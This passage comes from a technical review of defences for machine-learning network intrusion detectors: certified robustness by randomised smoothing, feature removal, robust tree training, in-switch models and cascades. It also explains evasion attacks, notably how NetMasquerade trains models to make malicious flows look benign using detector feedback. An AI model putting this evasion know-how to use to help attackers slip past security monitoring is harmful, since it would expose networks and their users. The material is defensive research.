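| ACID | 0.312 | 0.395 | 3.0 ms | 3.0 ms |

Shaping the noise therefore adds almost nothing to the computation at decision time, most of which goes to processing the copies. Certifying every flow on a busy 100 Gb/s link with 127,750 flows per second would take about 74 of these GPUs with CADE and about 380 with ACID.

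A second, nonlinear version of BARS has larger radii, such as 0.48 for ACID, but its theorem is weaker. The theorem compares the original flow under one noise distribution with the altered flow under another, which depends on the attacker's change. A deployed detector can't observe that change, so it can't use the right noise. The linear version's smaller radii are therefore safer to quote. BARS also learns separate noise for each class of traffic, but the class of a new flow isn't known in advance. If the detector chooses the noise based on an initial prediction, an attacker who changes that prediction also changes the noise, and the proof no longer applies directly.

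*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the radius by also using the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which shows how quickly the vote changes around the input. It divides the result among the features according to how sensitive the detector is to each. It also tries three kinds of noise, because Gaussian noise suits the $L_2$ norm while uniform noise suits $L_\infty$. The program uses 100 noisy copies of the input to predict a label and 10,000 to certify it.

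Most of MARS's improvements over BARS are tiny. In five of nine comparisons, the average radius grew by less than 0.25%, and only one class, password guessing over SSH, had a large gain (94%). Against real attacks on ACID, MARS raised accuracy by 34 points under an $L_\infty$ version of PGD and by 10 under EAD. Under EAD, MARS beat BARS by slightly more than it beat the undefended detector, which implies that BARS gave no protection against that attack.

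The radii for individual features are more useful to a defender than the average. ACID was least robust in the features that describe the time between packets and most robust in those that describe the length of outgoing packets. Delaying packets is one of the easiest changes an attacker can make, and a large average radius would hide that weakness.

### Padding, delays and inserted packets

Huang and colleagues leave inserted or deleted elements to future work. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers them together with padding and delays. It makes noisy copies of a flow by imitating an attacker's changes, then derives a region that limits all three kinds of change at once.

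A simpler method, random deletion, shows how a proof can cover insertions. If each copy keeps each packet with a probability of 20%, then 80% of the copies won't contain a dummy packet that an attacker inserts, and those copies look exactly like copies of the original flow. If $p$ is the malicious share of the vote on the original flow, the share after $m$ insertions is therefore at least $0.8^m p$. For $p = 0.966$, this lower bound is 77% after one insertion, 62% after two and 49% after three, so the guarantee covers up to two dummy packets.

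To provide the guarantee, the detector has to recognise an attack from a fifth of its packets, which is two packets on average for the ten-packet connection. In the Polish campus data, 65% of flows had at most two packets, and 64% of the copies of a two-packet flow would be empty. Keeping more packets makes attacks easier to detect but weakens the guarantee.

Yan and colleagues report significantly stronger guarantees than earlier methods, including BARS and random deletion, with very little loss of accuracy on clean traffic. They tested six traffic classifiers, ranging from one that uses flow statistics to large transformers, on two datasets. They used three attacks that combine padding or delays with inserted packets. Blanket trains a generative network to produce the changes, Amoeba uses reinforcement learning, and Prism models the traffic explicitly. These attacks are a much more realistic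 test than PGD on flow records.

The appendix allows six hours of computing to reproduce the main result for one classifier on one dataset. Those hours cover several defences and attacks, so they give little idea of the time per flow. Each noisy copy probably takes more processor time than in BARS, which adds noise to features that have already been extracted. Here the noise changes the packets, so the features must be extracted again for each copy, and extraction can take more processor time than running the model.

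Yan and colleagues also pair the certified classifier with an anomaly detector. A small change stays within the certified region and fails, while a large one makes the traffic look unusual and sets off the detector. They report high success at every attack strength they tried. The defence depends on large changes looking unusual, but they may not if the attack imitates benign traffic, as Debicha and colleagues' does.

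### Noise only on what the attacker controls

Li's Traffic-Aware Randomised Smoothing adds noise only to the features that a sender can set directly. The formula for the radius stays the same but applies only to changes in those features. Li tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen3, two language models with 8 billion parameters each.

The models first had to be trained on noisy examples. Without this, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was between 14% and 57% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic. Adding two noisy copies of each training flow raised it to between 68% and 100%.

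A radius of 0.05 covers very little, because an attacker allowed to change each of 14 features by 0.05 can move a flow a Euclidean distance of up to $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.187$. Li's main threshold is the radius that covers this largest change.

| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | Certified, Llama 3 | Certified, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69% | 55% |
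| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, two noisy training copies | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 3% | 4% |
| RT-IoT2022, four noisy training copies | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 66% | 65% |

The method failed on RT-IoT2022 until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, however, doubling them lowered Llama 3's certified accuracy at 0.05 from 76% to 61%. Each test used only 120 to 168 flows, so gaps of a few points mean little.

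Llama 3 abstained on 68% of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flows with plain smoothing and on only 8% with noise restricted to controllable features. But the model had been trained on the restricted noise, which put plain smoothing at a disadvantage. When Li trained a separate model with noise on every feature, the restricted version's lead in certified accuracy shrank from 72 points to 19 for Llama 3 and from 46 to 4 for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, plain smoothing then beat the restricted version with Llama 3, 99% to 82%. In another test with the same retrained models, noise on randomly chosen features did slightly better on average than noise on the controllable ones, 72% to 70%. A defender couldn't use random features, because the certificate would cover the wrong changes. Still, these results suggest that most of the gain came from training and testing with the same noise.

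A more serious problem is that the guarantee holds only if every feature that gets no noise stays exactly the same. In real traffic, an attacker who adds packets also changes the packet rate, which counts as indirectly controllable and gets no noise. Many feasible attacks therefore fall outside the certified set, even when the attacker directly changes only the permitted features. A defender could also add noise to the dependent features, though the classifier might then abstain more often, or could add noise to the packets and recompute the features from them, as CertTA does.

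The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to TCP flags, because setting one flag moves a feature by 1, more than twice the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at $\sigma = 0.25$. Li leaves a rigorous certificate for mixed numerical and categorical features to future work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided one for multimodal models with both discrete and continuous inputs, but not for traffic.

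Certifying one model on one dataset at three noise levels took Li one to two hours on a workstation GPU. For the 160 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, that is roughly 7 to 15 seconds per certificate. Li says that 200 passes per query rule out real-time use.

That verdict is about large language models, but Li also tested XGBoost and LightGBM, trained without noise, and certified between 37% and 80% of flows at a radius of 0.05. On RT-IoT2022, XGBoost reached 74%, close to the 76% Llama 3 reached with four noisy training copies. If a small tree model takes 5 µs per copy, all 220 copies take 1.1 ms. This is still too slow for the network sensor, which has 200 µs per flow on each core, but a log analysis system with several cores could handle it.

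### What a busy detector can still use

Before releasing a detector, engineers can certify it offline on a test set of known attacks. This gives the share of those attacks that the detector would still catch after any change within a given radius, which engineers can use to compare candidate models. However, the proof applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier alone to save time has no guarantee.

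The deployed vote can use far fewer noisy copies than the one used for certification. If all 200 copies of a test flow were classified as malicious and an attacker then moves the flow by 0.187, the formula above implies that at least 86% of noisy copies will still be classified as malicious. A majority vote of 11 copies would then miss the flow at most 0.2% of the time, and would take 55 µs with a 5 µs model. This small vote can't certify a useful radius for a new flow, but it keeps most of the protection measured offline.

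An attacker can resend the same flow in case different noise lets it through. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is as much as 45% over 320 attempts, the number of queries that the winners of the anti-phishing contest needed. Voting over 25 copies reduces this to about 0.3%, but the vote takes 125 µs, most of the sensor's time for each flow.

Li tested a vote of 20 copies against adversarial flows made with an XGBoost substitute model. The attack success rate fell from 16–19% to about 9% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and from 4–5% to below 2% on HIKARI-2021. The gains are modest for 20 times the computation, partly because the model trained on noise already resisted most of the attacks without a vote.

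Training on noise may therefore be the best option here, since it adds no computation to each decision. Wang and colleagues retrained ACID on flows with BARS noise and attacked its detection of password guessing. Both attacks had succeeded 100% of the time before retraining; PGD's success rate fell to 40%, but Blanket's fell only to 85%. Retraining CADE the same way also cut its false positive rate from 3.5% to 1.9%.

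Full certificates are practical if the detector computes them only for the few flows that a lighter check flags as doubtful. If 1% of flows on the busy link are doubtful, the detector would have to certify about 1,280 per second, which one GPU could do with CADE and linear BARS. Li's language models would need thousands of GPUs to do the same.

A certificate for an arriving flow proves that its label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If an attacker has altered the flow, the detector sees only the altered version. If it certifies that version as benign with a radius of 0.3, every flow within 0.3 of it gets the same label, possibly including the original attack. A small radius is more useful for detecting evasion, because evasion attacks often stop just past the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues flagged benign-looking flows whose average radius was below 0.2 and caught 92% of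 altered botnet flows, with 98% precision. An attacker who knew about this check could push the flow further from the boundary.

Deterministic certificates avoid the vote. For a linear detector that computes $w \cdot x + b$, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, which takes almost no time to calculate. For neural networks, CROWN-IBP replaces each nonlinear function with straight-line bounds and works out the range of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. The proof covers the base classifier itself, so engineers can certify the classifier offline and run it once per flow.

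In Wang and colleagues' comparison, CROWN-IBP took 59 seconds for 10,000 benign flows with CADE, while plain smoothing took 5.3 seconds. But they apparently ran CROWN-IBP 100 times with different radii to trace a full curve. Checking one radius takes one run, or about 0.6 seconds, which is roughly nine times faster than smoothing. Its average certified radius was 0.0080, close to plain smoothing's 0.0088 but less than half that of linear BARS. CROWN-IBP couldn't certify ACID, which uses sine functions for which no suitable straight-line bounds existed.

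## Can features, tree models or small networks resist evasion at no extra cost per decision?

Engineers can also make a detector harder to evade by removing features that attackers control, training decision trees for the worst case, or using a smaller neural network. These changes keep the computation per decision about the same or reduce it, though they may lower accuracy on ordinary traffic.

### Removing features that attackers control

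Suppose a linear detector scores a flow as $w \cdot x + b$ and flags it if the score is above zero. If an attacker can change each feature in a set $A$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in A} |w_i| .$$

Dropping a feature removes its term from the sum. Down-weighting it, for example by penalising its weight in the training loss, shrinks the term but keeps some of the information.

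With 20 controllable features, each with a weight of 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can lower the score by 0.1. Dropping 15 of these features cuts that to 0.025 if the other weights stay the same. But retraining may shift weight to the remaining five, and if their weights rise to 0.4 each, the attacker can lower the score by 0.1 again. The protection lasts only if the retrained detector relies on features that the attacker can't change.

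To choose which features to drop, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, score each one from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (easy to change). The score is the geometric mean of five parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. One part is zero for protocols, addresses and port numbers, because changing them would break the connection or the attack. Another depends on the number of values $V$ that the feature can take. It rises in a straight line from 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature to 1 at 255 values:

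$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{V-2}{253} .$$

Another part falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the feature correlates with more of the other features, because an attacker can't easily move correlated features in opposite directions. Neither of these two parts lowers the total much. For example, a yes-or-no feature that scores 1 on the other four parts still has a total of $0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87$.

The defender then drops the high-scoring features or masks them by replacing them with a neutral constant, so that the model's architecture stays the same. In tests on three public datasets, elShehaby and Matrawy found that detection remained good and evasion became much harder. The flow exporter also has fewer features to compute, which may save some time.

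Removing every feature an attacker can control would leave many detectors with little information. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lists 42 of 82 flow features as attacker-controllable. More than a dozen of the 42 depend on packet size, and a defender would have to drop all of those to prevent evasion by padding.

The other 40 are not entirely safe either. They include TCP flag counts and initial window sizes, although Li classes flags and window size as directly controllable. They also include the ratio of received to sent traffic, which an attacker can change by sending more packets.

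### How many features can a detector lose?

In a later study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They ranked 123 features by how well each separates the classes and trained networks on the top 12, 30 or more. The table shows results on unaltered traffic.

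| Features | Hidden layers | Recall | Precision | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 94.65% | 97.47% | 7.5 s |
| 12 | 5 | 95.82% | 99.86% | 31.2 s |
| 30 | 1 | 99.91% | 99.10% | 8.1 s |
| 30 | 5 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 31.2 s |
| 123 | 1 | 99.98% | 99.34% | 9.0 s |
| 123 | 5 | 99.98% | 99.61% | 37.1 s |

Cutting the features from 123 to 30 hardly affected accuracy, but cutting them to 12 made the smallest network miss more than 5% of attacks, up from about 0.1% at 30.

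Attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose above 30, which is consistent with the formula for the linear detector. However, some networks with 12 features were easier to evade than those with 30. The researchers attribute this to the detector relying heavily on a few features, so that any change affects an important one.

This is weaker evidence for dropping controllable features specifically. The ranking did not account for how much control an attacker has over each feature, and the attacks (FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD) could alter any feature. If the 30 most useful features are mostly packet sizes and timings, which an attacker can change, removing the rest would barely limit a real attacker.

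*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes the effect of feature reduction on robustness as insufficiently explored. One technique it covers, principal component analysis, replaces the original features with fewer weighted sums of them. This shortens the input but may not reduce the attacker's influence, because padding a packet can still change every sum.

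### Whisper and the order of packets

Dropping packet sizes and timings also discards useful information about attacks. *Realtime Robust Malicious Traffic Detection via Frequency Domain Analysis* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Whisper, a detector that keeps both but analyses the order in which they occur.

The program first turns each packet into a single number. It multiplies the packet's length, protocol number and time since the previous packet by fixed weights and adds the results. An optimiser chooses the weights beforehand so that the three properties interfere with each other as little as possible. The program then cuts the sequence of numbers $v_0, v_1, \dots$ into frames of 50 packets and applies a Fourier transform to each frame:

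$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{49} v_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/50} .$$

The size of $F_k$ shows how strongly the frame contains a pattern that repeats $k$ times. The program keeps 26 of the 50 values, because the others mirror them, and compresses their range with $\ln(|F_k|^2+1)/10$. During training, a clustering algorithm sorts frames of benign traffic into 10 groups. In operation, Whisper flags traffic that is much further from the nearest group's centre than benign traffic was in training.

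For example, suppose two frames each contain 25 large packets and 25 small ones, which alternate in one frame but are grouped in the other, with all the large packets first. The average, maximum and variance of packet size are identical, so a detector that uses only these statistics can't tell the frames apart. The Fourier transform separates them easily because alternation produces a strong high-frequency component, while the two blocks produce mostly low-frequency ones.

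Fu and colleagues measured average throughputs of 11.35 to 13.22 Gb/s on 17 processor cores, about 100 times as fast as Kitsune on the same server. That is around 1.27 million packets per second, or 13 microseconds of processor time per packet. A 100 Gb/s link with typical traffic of 5 to 10 million packets per second would need four to eight such servers. The processors dated from 2010, so current ones would be faster.

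The paper's introduction gives a detection latency of 0.06 seconds, but the detailed measurements range from 0.047 to 0.133 seconds, depending on the traffic. Clustering took only 0.13 milliseconds. Much of the rest was spent waiting for the program to collect the next group of packets.

To test evasion, the researchers mixed malicious packets with benign web and video packets, using up to eight benign packets per malicious packet. Whisper's AUC fell by at most 10.5% and ranged from 0.891 to 0.983, while Kitsune's fell by up to 35.4%. The researchers also tried other kinds of benign traffic and changed packet sizes and rates.

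None of these attacks searched for the changes that would best fool Whisper. A high AUC also doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses at the threshold an operator uses. Even without evasion, Whisper's false positive rate was typically about 1% and reached 23% for one attack.

### Attacks that learn to imitate benign traffic

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including Fu, built a much stronger attack, NetMasquerade, in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. The attacker first trains a language model to fill in hidden packet sizes and delays plausibly, using more than a million benign flows from public data. A second, smaller network then learns which parts of a malicious flow to replace with values the model generates.

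This second network learns by trial and error. The attacker sends a harmless flow with the same sizes and timings as the altered attack and checks for a reply, which means that the detector let the flow through. The training also penalises large changes and changes that would weaken the attack. NetMasquerade makes at most 10 modifications to a flow.

The table compares it with two simpler attacks limited to the same number of modifications. FlowLens and NetBeacon are detectors for programmable switches. Each figure is the share of malicious flows that evaded detection, averaged over 12 kinds of attack.

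| Detector | Random timing changes | Timing changes and injected packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |

Even the simple attack with injected packets evaded Whisper about half the time, so a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still be evaded often. NetMasquerade almost always succeeded, probably because an attacker who copies the order of benign packets also copies their frequencies. A frequency-based detector is therefore robust to careless mixing but not to close imitation of benign traffic.

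The attack usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes. Against NetBeacon, Liu and colleagues reached 70% of the final success rate with 500 probes and 89% with 1,000. They argue that so few probes would not trigger the scanning alarms in mainstream products.

However, the attacker has to learn whether each probe got through. Whisper is designed to inspect a copy of the traffic, which would normally hide its decisions, so the result applies most directly to a version of Whisper that controls an inline filter.

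*Detecting Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic in Real Time* (Fu, Li and Xu, 2023) describes HyperVision, a faster successor from part of the same team, which looks for suspicious patterns among flows. For example, thousands of nearly identical password guesses from one machine look suspicious together, even though each may look like an ordinary login. HyperVision builds a graph with network addresses as its points and flows as its links. It merges large numbers of similar short flows into one link, which keeps the graph small enough to analyse quickly.

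HyperVision processes at least 80.6 Gb/s, about six times Whisper's best figure, but its average latency is 0.83 seconds. An attacker who makes every flow look benign would still have to hide the pattern the flows form together, perhaps by using many addresses or working slowly, but a single targeted connection leaves no such pattern.

### Training trees for the worst case

A decision tree classifies a flow with a series of comparisons, such as whether the average packet is longer than 400 bytes. During ordinary training, the program tries many features and thresholds at each point in the tree and keeps the split that best separates benign from malicious flows. A common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two flows drawn at random from the same group have different labels. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes.

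Suppose a program has to split five benign and five malicious flows. Splitting on packet size separates them perfectly, so the impurity is 0. Splitting on the size of the server's replies leaves four flows of one class and one of the other on each side, so the impurity is 0.32. Ordinary training would split on packet size because that gives the lower impurity.

Now suppose that four of the malicious flows are so close to the packet-size threshold that a little padding would move them to the benign side. After the attack, that side holds five benign flows and four malicious ones, and the average impurity rises to 0.44. The attacker can't change the server's replies, so the other split stays at 0.32. Robust training chooses the split with the best worst case:

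$$\max_{j,\,\eta}\;\min_{\text{feasible moves}}\; \text{Gain}(j, \eta),$$

where $j$ is the feature, $\eta$ is the threshold and the gain is the reduction in impurity. In the example, this lowers accuracy on unaltered flows from 100% to 80%, but raises accuracy under attack from 60% to 80%. The finished tree still makes one comparison at each level, so it runs as fast as an ordinary tree of the same depth.

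*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets engineers limit how far each feature can move in each direction. An engineer rates the difficulty of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and the program allows larger changes to features that are easier to alter. This suits network traffic, where an attacker can easily pad a packet but often can't shrink one that carries necessary data. The program estimates the worst case by going through the flows that could cross a threshold and assigning each one to whichever side makes the split worse.

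They first tested the algorithm with the same limit for every feature. On four benchmark datasets, an attacker had to change the input 2.78 times as much to evade their boosted trees as to evade ordinary ones, and 3.52 times as much for random forests. Compared with an earlier robust training method, the required changes were 1.25 and 1.7 times as large.

They then used different costs to detect malicious links on Twitter. The best of 19 models raised the cost of evasion 10.6 times compared with ordinary training. It was also more accurate and had a lower false positive rate than a model from the earlier robust method. Allowing larger changes during training usually lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, but did not always make the model more robust, so engineers have to try several settings.

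The attack in this test was very strong, because the attacker had full knowledge of the model and used an exact optimisation method to find the successful evasion with the lowest total cost of changes. This makes the result more convincing than a test with FGSM or a transfer attack. But the 10.6-fold increase depends on the costs the researchers assigned to each feature, and the test used Twitter links rather than network flows. A defender would have to estimate the costs for traffic and repeat the test.

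The exact attack can take up to an hour to produce one example, which makes it impractical for generating training data. Methods that account for the worst case when choosing each split are much faster. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, which calculates the worst-case Gini impurity with a formula. On average, GROOT trained about 100 times as fast as TREANT, a more flexible method. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains that TREANT runs an iterative solver for every split.

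GROOT's training time grows with the number of samples $n$ as $n \log n$, the same rate as for ordinary trees. It still trains more slowly than the standard scikit-learn library, partly because it checks more candidate splits. A later comparison, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), found that GROOT forests and another method, Robust random forests, offered the best accuracy and robustness for their training time.

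Ordinary tree models can be very fragile. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% on unaltered traffic to about 27% after FGSM changes of 0.01, while a convolutional neural network kept 95.48% accuracy. A forest has no gradient, so the changes were presumably computed on another model and transferred. But in Alatawi's experiments, LightGBM caught about three-quarters of the transferred adversarial flows without any special training. A company that already uses trees should therefore test its own model before assuming it is fragile or safe.

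### Dividing the problem among small trees

*Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues, 2026) replaces a large forest with a few single trees. Its method, SCAL, groups similar kinds of traffic and trains a separate tree for each group to tell the kinds within it apart.

To measure similarity, the program builds a compression model for each class of traffic and compresses every training payload with each model. A payload shrinks most under the model for traffic that resembles it, so the program compares compressed lengths and groups classes whose lengths are strongly correlated, such as different denial-of-service attacks. In operation, a distributor sends each packet to one group, and that group's tree makes the final decision.

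The table compares SCAL with a random forest, the best single model overall in their tests.

| Dataset | Forest size | SCAL size | Reduction | Forest F1 | SCAL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 85.6 MB | 2.5 MB | 34 times | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 5,258 MB | 125 MB | 42 times | 0.701 | 0.735 |
| IoT | 46.6 MB | 0.18 MB | 257 times | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| VNAT | 1,236 MB | 15.0 MB | 82 times | 0.730 | 0.770 |

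The headline 257-fold reduction comes from the IoT dataset, where SCAL found no useful way to divide the problem. That reduction came from replacing a forest with one small tree, which an engineer could do without SCAL. On the other datasets, the reductions were 34-fold to 82-fold.

Zhou and colleagues report training times but no decision times. SCAL should be faster than the forest because each packet goes through the distributor and at most one local tree, instead of every tree. Size also affects speed, since a 2.5 MB model can stay in a processor's fast cache, while a 5 GB forest needs many slow fetches from main memory.

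The evidence on robustness is limited. The researchers used the Cube attack, which changes random subsets of the inputs and keeps the changes that help the attack. F1 fell sharply for every model on every dataset. They report that SCAL did as well as the other models or better, but they show the results only in charts and give no numerical results for the stronger version of the attack.

On the IoT data, five models kept high accuracy under attack by classifying nearly everything as benign. More than 95% of that traffic is benign, so a detector that misses every attack can still be 95% accurate.

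SCAL's inputs are also mostly payload bytes, and changing them at random would probably break many attacks. The test therefore shows little about how well SCAL would resist feasible changes. SCAL's smaller size apparently did not make it easier to evade, but all the models were easy to evade.

### Are smaller neural networks harder to evade?

In the *No-Defense Defense* experiments, attacks succeeded more often as the networks grew from one hidden layer to five, for all three attack methods and every size of change to the input. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, were harder to evade than networks with either of two smoother alternatives. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

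The researchers report that a shallow ReLU network with fewer features resisted attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained networks that used every feature. If this holds more widely, defenders could use a network that is both more robust and faster to train and run.

The experiments used only gradient attacks, though. A network can resist these even when a small change to the input would fool it, because its gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. Attacks that try random changes or transfer examples from another network would help rule this out.

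Small models are not always robust either. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) found that KitNET, the set of small autoencoders inside Kitsune, had almost the best detection performance of the models tested but the highest evasion rate.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Engineers often start with a large network and compress it. Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, so the processor can handle more of them at once. Distillation can shrink a single large network as well as an ensemble. All three can speed up decisions, but their effect on robustness depends on the model.

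Pruning reduces both the attacker's influence and the detector's safety margin. Suppose a linear detector has three weights of 0.5 and 20 weights of 0.02, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.05. The attacker can lower the score by at most 0.095, so a malicious flow with a score of 0.10 would stay above zero. Pruning the 20 small weights means the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.075. But if those weights had contributed 0.03 to the flow's score, the flow now starts at 0.07 and the attack succeeds.

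Quantisation shifts scores by rounding the weights. In a linear detector with 30 features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and weights between −1 and 1, rounding the weights to 8 bits typically shifts a score by about 0.007, which is negligible. Rounding to 4 bits typically shifts it by about 0.12, more than the attacker in the pruning example could achieve. Rounding can raise or lower a score, so some flows become harder to disguise and others easier.

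Rounding the values inside a network can also make it look more robust than it is. A rounded value stays constant for small changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no useful direction. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function, as engineers do when they train such networks.

In distillation, a small network learns to match a larger one's scores on the training flows, but it may give quite different scores to slightly altered flows. Adding adversarial examples to the distillation data should help, but this requires more training.

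Engineers therefore need to attack the compressed model they will deploy, and to include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. A certificate for the original network, such as a CROWN-IBP proof, doesn't cover the compressed one either, because compression changes the weights on which the proof depends.

### Models inside switches and network cards

Compression is essential on a programmable switch, which has to process packets within nanoseconds and often can't multiply. The chip has a fixed series of stages, each of which can look up part of a packet in a table and carry out a simple action, such as an addition, based on the matching entry. A decision tree fits this design well because it consists of comparisons.

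A neural network needs many multiplications. N3IC, an early system for programmable network cards, avoids them by restricting every weight and input to +1 or −1. If $m$ of 128 inputs match their weights, the products sum to $2m - 128$, so the card only has to compare bits and count matches. Counting is still hard for a switch, because a 128-bit count takes 14 stages and each pipeline in the Tofino 1 chip has 12.

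*Brain-on-Switch* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses lookup tables instead. It restricts the values passed between layers to +1 or −1 but keeps the weights at full precision. The tables store each layer's precomputed output for every possible input, so the switch never multiplies. A layer with $n$ input bits needs $2^n$ table entries, so 18 bits need 262,144.

The neural network in Brain-on-Switch reads packet lengths and the delays between packets in a short sliding window. In a test with four kinds of botnet traffic, Brain-on-Switch had an F1 score of 0.974 under normal load, compared with 0.782 for the tree-based NetBeacon and 0.542 for N3IC. A larger model outside the switch, which typically handles fewer than 5% of flows, contributed to Brain-on-Switch's score.

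*Pegasus* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) saves table space by grouping similar inputs. It splits the input into short pieces, finds the group each piece belongs to, looks up a stored result for that group's centre, and adds the results. In one example, the switch has to apply $0.4x + 1$ to 3 and 7. It places them in a group whose centre is (2, 7.5) and returns 1.8 and 4 instead of the exact answers, 2.2 and 3.8.

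This approximation lowered accuracy by 1.08% on average compared with the same models at full precision. Throughput under idealised conditions was more than 600 times that of a four-GPU server.

Grouping can both hinder and help evasion. A change within a group has no effect on the output, but a tiny change across a boundary makes the output jump. The model then behaves something like a large decision tree, which blocks simple gradient attacks but not a random search.

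The evaluations of Brain-on-Switch and Pegasus measure accuracy, speed and hardware use, but not resistance to evasion. Pegasus includes an autoencoder that recognised unfamiliar malware and flooding attacks, with average AUCs between 89.4% and 99.0%, but nobody had altered that traffic to avoid detection.

*Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings* (2021) studied how attackers can evade switch-based security programs or use them to disrupt legitimate traffic. The most direct evidence on learned models comes from Liu and colleagues, whose attack evaded FlowLens and NetBeacon 97% to 98% of the time. Their testbed was a server with an ordinary network card, so they probably ran both detectors in software. Moving the same model to a switch would not change which flows it misses.

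Brain-on-Switch and most of the Pegasus models also rely on packet lengths and delays, which NetMasquerade manipulates. The hardware speeds up decisions but doesn't make those features harder to imitate. When a switch drops malicious flows, the attacker also gets the pass-or-fail signal that NetMasquerade needs for training.

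## Can a system spend its defence only on suspicious traffic?

Certificates, diffusion cleaning and large ensembles take too long to run on every flow of a busy link, but an operator could reserve them for suspicious flows. A cascade runs a fast check on every flow and a slower one only on flows that remain in doubt. A triggered defence stays off, or runs at a minimal level, until a monitor detects signs of an attack.

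### When a cascade saves time

Suppose the cheap check takes time $c$, the deep check takes $d$, and the cheap check escalates a share $q$ of flows. The mean time per flow is

$$\bar{t} = c + q\,d .$$

Running the deep check on every flow would take $d$, so the cascade saves time only if

$$c < (1-q)\,d .$$

A cascade saves time only if its first check takes less time than the deep checking it avoids. If the deep check takes 100 µs and 10% of flows need it, a first check of 5 µs lowers the mean time per flow to 15 µs. A first check of 95 µs raises it to 105 µs, which is slower than running the deep check on every flow. Work that every flow needs with or without the cascade, such as extracting features, doesn't affect the comparison.

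The formula also shows which stage to speed up, because the deep check accounts for most of the time once $d$ exceeds $c/q$. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) makes the same calculation for two-stage checks on web requests. If the operator escalates 5% of benign traffic, the deep stage takes more total time than the cheap stage once a deep check takes more than 20 times as long as a cheap one. If the operator escalates 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 times as long.

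A cascade can also lower attack recall, because the deep check never examines attacks that the lightweight check passes as benign. If the lightweight check escalates 80% of attacks and the deep check detects 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. Even a perfect deep check would raise this only to 80%.

### How AMDS decides what is suspicious

In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) built a three-stage cascade for network intrusion detection. They trained six classifiers on 50,000 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, logistic regression and a small neural network. Each sorts traffic into seven classes, one benign and six malicious. The system then uses three signals to judge whether someone has tampered with a flow.

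Entropy measures how uncertain the ensemble is:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the ensemble's probability for class $c$. It is 0 if the ensemble is certain and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two classes.

Disagreement is the variance of the six models' probabilities for each class, averaged over the classes. An altered flow may fool some models and not others, which raises the variance.

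The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a flow's features $x$ are from the average benign flow $\mu$:

$$A = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. In benign traffic, for example, packet counts and byte counts usually rise together. A flow with many packets and few bytes therefore gets a large distance, even if both numbers are ordinary on their own.

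The program rescales the signals to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights that sum to 1:

$$S = \alpha \hat{H} + \beta \hat{D} + \gamma \hat{A} .$$

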